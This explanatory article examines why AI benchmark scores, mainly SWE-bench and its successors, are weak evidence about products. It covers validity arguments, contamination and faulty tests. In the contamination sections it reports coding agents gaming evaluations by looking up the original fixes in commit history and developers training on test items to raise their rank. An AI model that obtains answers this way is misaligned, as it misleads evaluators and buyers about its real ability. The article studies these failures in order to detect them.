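# The limits of AI model benchmarks as evidence about AI products

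## What is a model benchmark, and what does a score have to show before it says anything about a product?

A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each task, called an item, might be a multiple-choice question, a photograph to label or a bug to fix. The grader, which determines whether an answer counts as correct, may be an answer key, automated tests, a person or another language model. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores.

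*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses a simple benchmark, the handwriting test MNIST, as its introductory example. Each item is a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the model has to name the digit, and the score is the share it names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Researchers call a benchmark like this saturated, because the top models all score so close to the maximum that the score no longer separates them.

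Benchmarks for language models usually also need a harness, the software that gives the model a prompt, connects it to tools such as a command line, limits its attempts and collects the result. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs this software to do a task such as fixing a bug. Testing an "agent", meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, tests the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness can greatly affect the score. GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on one set of coding tasks depending on the harness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

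A product is what users receive, which includes the model, its instructions, data, tools, interface and safeguards, and the computers that serve it. Under the EU AI Act, a model is likewise an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a hypothetical research assistant for a group of employment lawyers in Ontario. A benchmark score for the underlying model is evidence about only one of the assistant's seven parts, the particular build of the model. The other six are an index of the firm's legal database, retrieval settings, a standing set of instructions, a memo template, a component that validates citations, and a written procedure for the lawyers who review each memo.

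### How benchmarks came to steer the field

Machine learning rests on splitting data into a training set and a test set, which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls "one simple trick". Developers may do anything they like with the training set, but they use the test set only to rank the finished models. Without the split, a model could score perfectly by memorising its examples.

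The split also gives the score a statistical meaning. If s_i is 1 when the model gets item i right and 0 when it does not, the score on n items is (s_1 + … + s_n)/n. Researchers want to know the average the model would achieve over the whole population from which the items came. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the score is a good estimate of this average if the model is independent of the test items (nobody trained it on them, for instance), the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, but the margin of error is then wider.

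The American defence research agency DARPA made this method the norm in the late 1980s, after two decades of disappointment. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, had asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in a single summer. Promises like this went unmet, the government cut funding, and DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. They chose concrete problems with public training data and unseen test data. In 1987, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the agency's first speech-to-text benchmark showed that the AI systems of the day did no better than "dumb" statistical methods, which contributed to another loss of funding.

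ImageNet made benchmarks central to AI research. In its best-known contest, models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including 90 dog breeds. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, and within a few years neural networks dominated the field. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers adopted several techniques that are now standard, such as dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training), because they improved ImageNet results. A new method had to beat the best existing score to be taken seriously, so researchers were in effect using the benchmark to choose which ideas to pursue.

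That is a sensible job for a benchmark, since researchers choosing between two methods only need to know which does better on a common problem. But people now also use the scores to judge products. Hardt notes that the heads of technology companies quote their models' scores to shareholders on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of some 14,000 college-level questions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. These readers want to know whether a product is worth buying, which benchmarks were not designed to show.

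### SWE-bench, step by step

The coding benchmark SWE-bench shows how much can separate a benchmark score from a decision to buy a product. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's automated tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 items.

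For each item, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the project as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines of code. It must produce a patch, or set of edits, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it, so they check that the fault is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else has broken. The patch counts only if every test in both groups passes. Nobody reads the code, so a clumsy patch that passes scores the same as an elegant one. The reference solution is the original programmer's fix, which averages about 33 lines.

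One item comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reports that a function named kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test calls kernS with the same input and checks that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's reviewers found no problems with this item because the report describes the bug clearly and the test accepts any correct fix.

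Many other items were flawed, and in 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's makers to remove them. They had 93 experienced Python developers review 1,699 of the items, with three developers assigned to each. They discarded an item if any of the three found a serious flaw in its description or tests. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI drew the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The reviewers estimated that 196 of these would take a programmer less than fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

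The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original items. By February 2026, the best score on the Verified subset was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the subset that month because, it said, faulty tests and leaked answers had made them unreliable (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

### Four inferences from a score to a verdict on a product

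Educational testing has dealt with this kind of problem for decades. On the view that the measurement scholar Michael Kane developed, validity belongs to a particular reading of a score and the use somebody makes of it, and a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself. The reader has to spell out the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion and support each one. Freiesleben and Zezulka bring this approach to machine learning, and Reynolds follows it as far as deployed products. For a product built on a benchmarked model, the argument needs four inferences:

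1. from the score to skill on unseen items of the same kind;
2. from that skill to the ability the benchmark claims to measure;
3. from the ability to the product's performance in its own setting;
4. from the product's performance to a benefit for its users.

All four presuppose that the grader marked the answers correctly in the first place.

The train/test split exists to support the step from a benchmark score to performance on unseen items. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the American standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the items in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ noticeably. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set with new photographs, following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it,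 although their order stayed the same.

Inferring a named ability from skill on the items is harder, because the same results fit many descriptions. Reynolds makes this point with an argument borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a model answers legal questions well when the relevant documents come with the question. Its success fits both "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions from supplied text". The two descriptions differ only in whether they cover work that the benchmark leaves out, such as finding the current law, so adding a thousand more items of the same type would not settle which is right. SWE-bench scores likewise fit both "software engineering" and "repairing documented faults in 12 well-known Python projects".

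A product is a different system from the model a benchmark tests, and it runs in different surroundings. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists what a programming team has that SWE-bench lacks: private code libraries the model has never seen, in-house conventions, files of standing instructions, and a dozen extensions that divide the model's attention. A model may do well in a bare test harness and poorly in this setting, or the reverse.

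How much a product benefits its users also depends on what they do with its output. A product that drafts good memos in seconds saves a lawyer little time if checking each memo takes as long as writing it would.

The argument fails if any of the four steps fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, which nobody can cross if one span is down. A sound early step also does not guarantee that a later one is sound. Reynolds goes further and argues that even two sound steps may not support the conclusion when combined. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions about supplied text correctly, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research product. Both findings can be true even if the product overlooks a controlling precedent in one out of five requests and the lawyers never notice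 because their procedure does not include a fresh search. A fifth of the finished memos would then be defective, and neither study would have detected the problem, because the benchmark involved no searching and the lawyers were counting a different kind of error.

The trouble can persist even when two studies concern the same systems, requests and errors. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The chance of a given final result is

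P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B).

For each possible state of the draft, the formula multiplies how often review of such a draft leads to the final result by how often systems with that score produce one, then adds the products. The B in the first factor is hard to account for, because a study of reviewers normally yields one catch rate for all systems. That rate is right only if reviewers do equally well whichever system wrote the draft.

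In a hypothetical example, a low-scoring system makes 20 errors in 100 drafts, mostly crude ones, and reviewers catch 19. A high-scoring system makes 10 errors in 100 drafts, mostly subtle ones, and reviewers catch 5. Overall, reviewers catch 24 of the 30 errors, or 80%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that 4 errors will remain for the low scorer and 2 for the high scorer. In fact 1 and 5 remain, so the finished work is worse with the system that has the higher benchmark score.

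### The engineering director

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can take over a bug-triage rotation, and reorganises a team around it. The score means that some model, in some harness, produced patches that passed the tests on 350 of 500 items. Ganhotra's main complaint is that the director knows so little about those 350. The model may have seen some of the answers in training, and hidden tests may have required things the task never mentioned. OpenAI has since rejected the benchmark as a measure of the strongest models.

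Even if the 70% were fully reliable, the director's conclusion would not follow. Triage is largely deciding which reports describe real faults, which repeat an earlier report and which can wait. Every item in SWE-bench comes from an issue that a programmer has already fixed and a project has already accepted, so the benchmark's makers had done the triage before the model was given anything. The director's own code is presumably not one of the 12 public projects either, and the vendor's product may use a different harness from the one behind the score. Whether the reorganised team would get through its bugs faster also depends on how much time its members spend checking patches, and the slide offers no evidence about that.

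### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, and some criticism of them goes too far. They grew up as a way to track research, which requires showing only that newer methods beat older ones on a common problem, a much weaker conclusion than a purchase requires. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the ImageNet record good enough to support that weaker conclusion, as long as the claim is about how models rank and not about their absolute error rates.

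Benchmarks also allow comparison under equal conditions, if those conditions are enforced. The SWE-bench leaderboard offers two views for this reason. The full table includes whole systems with very different designs, so a high rank may be due as much to the harness as to the model. The second table shows results for models run in the same minimal harness, with a command line and no other tools, which makes a difference in score much easier to attribute to the model. Even so, according to the site, results from different major versions of that harness may not be comparable.

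For a buyer, the most practical use of a benchmark score is to narrow a shortlist. Microsoft advises treating a score as a filter: a model at 30% on SWE-bench is probably not ready for production, and a fall from 85% to 70% between two versions of a model is a sign that something has gone wrong, but a five-point lead is not a reason to switch. A model at 88% may well work better for a team, and cost less, than one at 92% if it handles the team's own code better. As a first test, Microsoft suggests running five to ten of the team's everyday tasks on both models in the team's own setup.

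## Do high scores reflect skill, or answers the model has already seen?

A benchmark score is evidence of skill on new tasks only if the benchmark's tasks were new to the model. For language models they often are not, because developers train these models on vast amounts of text from the web, and most benchmarks are on the web too. Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's items or answers before or during the test. A contaminated model can get full credit for a correct answer that it could not have worked out.

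### How the answers get in

A model is most simply exposed to the answers when its training data includes a copy of the benchmark. A program that gathers web pages for training may collect the benchmark's files too. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, add that test items can also enter through the example questions and answers that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, and that some developers include them on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its reference solutions were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, and many developers train models on the same projects.

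Deleting exact copies of test items does not solve the problem. The training data can still contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions, forum discussions, and text generated by another model that had seen the items (Song, Yan and colleagues, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026).

A model can learn the answer to a benchmark item from text unrelated to the benchmark. One item in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning on this item, mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Django's public release notes include this fact, and a developer searching the training data for copies of SWE-bench would have had no reason to remove them.

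A model with tools can also look up the answer during the test. It may find the original fix through a web search or in the project files the testers supplied.

### Copying from the commit history

Programmers store their code in Git, a system that records every change to a project as a "commit". If a coding item gives the model a project from before a bug was fixed, but the copy also contains later commits, the model can look up the fix with one command.

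*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to repair bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code out of web content. The testers had left the project's full history in place, and the bug description hinted that the fault was a regression, meaning that something which once worked had broken. Before editing any code, the agent searched the history for the relevant issue number, found the commit that fixed the bug and read the change.

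This happened on a large scale in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and, according to Ganhotra, withdrew the recommendation in July because about 30% of the tasks were faulty. Those faults are separate from the copying, which Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran models in the public version of the test environment and in a version with identical project files but no later commits. The selected scores below are averages over five runs.

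| Model | Public version | Later commits removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | −3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | −0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | +0.50 |

Most of the tested models' scores barely changed, because those models rarely looked at the commit history. This uneven effect does more harm than a uniform rise in scores would have, because it changes the models' ranking. Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by 2.9 points on the public version, but trailed it by 3.1 points without the later commits.

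The habit also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the project's history before every edit, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. When they removed the later commits and restored the usual prompt, it scored 49.7%. So a harness with a sensible-looking instruction to check past changes could add 15 points to a model's score without making it better at repairing code.

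SWE-bench Multilingual, a 300-task set covering several programming languages, had the same fault. The software that built its test environments removed later commits from Python projects but not from the others, and agents used the identification numbers in the task descriptions to find the fixes. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models in one harness before and after correcting the fault. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5, and no model's score rose.

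In a May 2026 audit, Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, marked Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as having "cheated" in this way on more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed, as reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an interest in the result, and its figure for Opus 4.6 is well above that of Gupta and colleagues, who found that the model opened the exact fix in solved attempts on 4.67% of tasks. However, they call their figure a lower bound because it leaves out other commands that reveal the same change. "Cheated" is also debatable, since programmers normally read a project's history. The testers' mistake was to supply a history that included changes made after the point at which the task was set.

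In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because of the copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the switch raised OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Copying cannot explain all of that rise, because the new test has different tasks as well as a cleaner environment.

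*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that blocking only web search or only the commit history is not enough, because both lead to the same fix. Gupta and colleagues switched off internet access in all their SWE-Bench Pro runs, and the models still found fixes in the history. The testers in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hide the history until grading and block GitHub's addresses. They warn that the official test environments may still leave these routes open, and that stronger models may find new ones.

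Such precautions can make scores understate a model's skill. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) banned web retrieval, even though some task descriptions contain links and images that the model then could not open. Where the history commands could not be disabled, it counted any otherwise successful attempt that used one as a failure, even if the model learned nothing from the history.

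### Practice without the answers

A model can also do well because its developers trained it on the same kind of task, without ever showing it the test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", which they distinguish from contamination and do not regard as malpractice. The term covers any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding many multiple-choice questions when the model will face a multiple-choice exam.

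Some models have had more practice on a test's tasks than others, which distorts comparisons between them. Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asks whether one would prefer a weaker student who prepared well or a stronger student who prepared less. Anyone who wants the stronger student has to correct for preparation. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same preparation by training each finished model a little further on the same set of task examples before running the test. This needs far less computing than retraining the models from scratch.

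Before the correction, newer models seemed to get more accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than older models did from the same amount of computing in their main training phase. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after equal preparation, old and new models followed the same curve of accuracy against computing, so the apparent gain in efficiency came from preparation for the test. Researchers had also reported "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones. After the correction, this abruptness largely disappeared, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes.

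The remedy of training every model for the test before comparing scores is hard to apply to commercial models, because outsiders can train them further only if the company allows it. It also doesn't correct for memorised items, because a model that has stored the answers still has them after the other models have been trained. A firm that needs exactly the task in the test may not want the correction, and can reasonably choose the model that is already well prepared. The correction matters to a firm that reads the score as a sign of wider ability.

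### Searching the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to look for the benchmark in the training text. A developer breaks each benchmark item into short runs of words, searches the training data for the same runs, and removes or reports any text that shares too many of them. More thorough checks also search for near-copies and compare the texts' meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) used all three methods to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks.

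That comparison covered the wording of the tasks but not the reference answers, so a training text that discussed only the answer, as Django's release notes do, could go undetected. It also covered only the 1,535 added tasks, not the much larger body of text that a language model first learns from.

Outsiders cannot search a model's training data for test questions, because they do not have the data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests.

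The nearest substitute for searching a model's training data is searching the web. Reddy M and Karmakar took 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the exam's 57 subjects, and put the opening of each into a search engine. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. Overall, 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions. The search also can't establish whether a particular model trained on a question, because the model's training data may leave out pages that are on the web and include questions that the top five results miss.

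A canary string is a unique, meaningless sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file, so that AI developers can find and remove any training document that contains it. If a model can later produce the string, it was probably trained on the files. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that benchmark makers password-protect their files. Filtering misses any copy without the string, such as a question that somebody pasted into a forum. It would not have protected SWE-bench either, because the original fixes are in ordinary software projects, where nobody had a reason to add a canary string.

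### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

A tester who can't see the training data can still try to get the model to reproduce the answers. OpenAI did this in the study that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had become suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including the Django task with the unmentioned parameter.

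OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in the benchmark, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. GPT-5 could change the instructions, reword the question or write the first words of the reply for the other model to continue, adjusting its approach after each response.

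After every turn, a model judge assessed how much new, task-specific information the turn had revealed and graded the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answers, so its questions could have given them away. A second judge checked the "strong" cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the ones OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced material they should not have known:

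- GPT-5.2, given the task's number and part of one sentence from the description, named the right file and function and wrote out the exact condition that the original programmer had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy package Astropy, along with the file, the function and the programmer's comment, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given nothing about the task except its number, produced details of the description and the complete fix, with the correct line numbers.

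This is strong evidence of exposure, because a model is very unlikely to guess another programmer's comment word for word. But OpenAI published only one transcript per model and didn't report how many tasks each could reproduce, so the study shows that all three had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much. The method can also miss exposure. A model may have learned something useful from a text without being able to recite it, and 15 turns may not be enough to get it to reproduce a text it has memorized.

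When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix. But companies have kept finding signs of memorisation there. Ganhotra quotes footnotes from two launches in 2026. OpenAI reported "evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

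Fill-in-the-blank probes are easier to run but harder to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to supply it. They also blanked out a long word in the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model recovered at least half of the option or exactly the right word, which gave an average contamination rate of 72.5%. They compared this with random guessing, which would almost never succeed. That baseline is too low, because language models learn to predict words from context and may correctly fill blanks in sentences that were not in their training data. Running the same probe on newly written questions would have shown how often that happens.

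### Rewriting the questions

Another approach is to reword a question without changing the knowledge needed to answer it. The model's accuracy should fall if it has only memorised the original question, but stay about the same if it knows the subject.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with 100 MMLU questions in six subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the question's main subject without naming it. The six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B had the largest drops, each scoring 14.6 points lower on the indirect versions than on the originals.

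Scores fell, as they would if the models had memorised answers, but the experiment is weak. With about 17 questions per subject, a few answers can change a result substantially. An indirect question is harder even for someone who has never seen the original, because the reader must first work out what the question refers to. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test probably collected its answers incorrectly. The figures for the average drop on indirect questions also disagree, since the breakdown by subject implies 11.5 points and the breakdown by model gives 7.0. The six models were already well behind the frontier when the study appeared in March 2026.

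Song and colleagues looked for models that do better when a question is damaged. One copy of a model passes a multiple-choice question to another copy, which answers it. In the control condition, the first copy passes on the question as completely as it can. In the other condition, several copies each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy works from their combined output. A model that has not already seen the benchmark should not score higher on the damaged versions than on the intact one. In many cases scores did rise, by amounts that varied between models, and Song and colleagues conclude that the fragments had triggered memories of the benchmark.

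A more innocent possibility is that several retellings, written by copies of a capable model that have read the whole question, contain hints about the answer or emphasise different useful details. Song and colleagues allow for this in their mathematics but assume that the effect is small.

### Writing new questions

The most convincing test uses items that did not exist when the model was trained. The best-known early example is modelled on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a matching set, GSM1k, from scratch and without help from any language model. They began with 2,108 problems and removed those that failed their checks, including any that a second person answered differently. They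 then trimmed the rest so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

Scores could drop on new problems because those problems are harder, so the team tested for that. People shown five problems and asked to pick the one from GSM1k were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old set and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

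Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on the old ones in GSM8k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was one cause, although the relationship was loose. But the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop, and even the affected models had real skill. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

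Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the strongest models' scores didn't drop on new problems. Their developers might have cleaned the training data better, or the models might have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the old problems no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

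Coding benchmarks from the same period looked worse. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared performance on the items that most and least resembled a model's training data. According to Ganhotra, they found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% on HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short programming problems. Memorised answers may not explain the whole gap, since problems that appear often in public code may also be easier.

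Benchmark makers have since tried to keep their items new. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) records the date of each programming problem it collects, so testers can limit a model's score to problems that appeared after its training data ends. People wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and, as Epoch AI notes, never submitted them to the projects concerned, so there is no public fix to find. GSM1k's makers kept their problems private at first. These measures work for a while, but a dated problem is new only to models trained before that date, and testing a commercial model on private problems means sending them to the company's servers. A new problem may also closely resemble an old one.

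### How much did the score rise?

A simple formula shows why it is so hard to correct a contaminated score. Let c be the share of items the model has seen, m its accuracy on those, and s its accuracy on items it has not seen. Then

score = c·m + (1 − c)·s.

Suppose a model has seen 30% of a benchmark's items, gets 95% of those right, and gets 50% of the rest right. Its score is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.635, or 63.5%. If the seen and unseen items are equally hard, exposure has raised its score by 13.5 points, from 50%. A better model that had seen none of the items and solved 60% of them would rank below it.

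With c and m in hand, anyone could rearrange the formula and recover s:

s = (score − c·m) / (1 − c).

But people outside the company rarely know c or m, and the result depends heavily on both. With a score of 63.5% and m at 95%, the model's accuracy on new items would be 60% if it had seen 10% of the items, and 32% if it had seen half. Estimates of c can differ by more than that. For the same 513 MMLU questions, Reddy M and Karmakar's web search flagged 13.8% and their blank-filling probe flagged 72.5%.

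The other unknown, m, is no easier to find. A tester who knew exactly which items a model had seen would still need to know how it would have done on them if it hadn't seen them. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU scores. They multiply accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4. Their estimate is proportional to that factor, which they did not measure on these models.

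Proof that a model saw the answers is therefore not proof that they raised its score. The commit-history experiments are unusual because testers could remove the source of the answers and run the same model again. Even there, the share of tasks on which a model opened the fix didn't match the drop in its score. GPT-5.4 opened the exact fix in solved attempts on 5.33% of tasks but lost only 3.32 points without the later commits, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 did so on fewer tasks, 4.67%, but lost 6.87 points, which suggests that it was also getting help from parts of the history that the count left out. Nobody can remove a web page from a trained model in the same way, and retraining a large model without it would be extremely expensive.

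The formula also helps reconcile GSM1k with OpenAI's findings. Exposure adds c × (m − s) points, so it matters most where a model would otherwise fail. A model that already solves 95% of new arithmetic problems gains almost nothing from having seen the old ones. On a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests require a parameter name that the task never mentions, s is close to zero, so nearly all of a model's chance of passing comes from remembering the project. The 31 tasks that made OpenAI suspicious make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about the same size as the 6-point rise in the best published score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

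Scores have since risen much higher. OpenAI's reviewers had judged about 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of faults in the tests or descriptions. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%. Gupta and colleagues measured Claude Opus 5.0 at 96.6% with internet access switched off, so it must have passed at least 65 of those 82 tasks in an average run. Some of that may be skill, since a strong model can infer a project's naming habits from its code, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. But a model that had seen the fixes would also be expected to pass that many tests with unstated requirements, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

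## Are the tasks and the grading correct?

A model may fail a task because the task is faulty, or pass without doing what the task required. SWE-bench Verified has about 82 faulty tasks, and audits of other benchmarks have found faults at similar or higher rates.

### Four faults in coding tasks

The bug reports and tests in SWE-bench and its successors come from ordinary software development. The tests were written to confirm one particular fix, and colleagues who found a report unclear could ask about it. A model in a benchmark has to work from the description alone. Using this material as an exam can therefore lead to four kinds of fault in the tasks and grading.

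Overly strict tests require details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reports that pylint's diagram-drawing program ignores type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name, but the task description never mentions it. If a patch draws the diagrams correctly without a function of that name, the test file still crashes on loading and the patch fails. OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail for this reason.

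Some prompts omit whole requirements. In one task from the algebra library SymPy, the prompt describes only one fault, in which a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero in certain cases. The original change fixed this fault and two others, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

A misleading prompt points the model away from what the tests accept. The Decoder describes a SWE-Bench Pro task from the Open Library project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

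These three faults lower scores, but tests that check too little raise them, because an incomplete or wrong solution can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from fetching them again. The tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

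Tests that are too strict may lead a buyer to overlook a good model, while tests that are too weak pass unfinished work, which the buyer's own programmers will have to discover later.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests that checked for unstated requirements, and 5.1% had other problems.

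The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3 kept failing them, and a task that rejects correct solutions is very likely to end up in such a sample. The audit did not examine the other 362 tasks. If those were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The audit was also poorly suited to finding weak tests, since o3 would tend to pass a task that accepts incomplete work. The research organisation Epoch AI gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the full set on its page about SWE-bench Verified.

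In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, without the original fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They flagged a task only when both models answered no. Among tasks that earlier reviews had identified as clear cases, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. One of these involves a web form that crashes when somebody enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0", although the description doesn't include a required return value.

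The top 30 submissions to the benchmark solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on details that the descriptions left open. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests without breaking anything else, and 61% passed.

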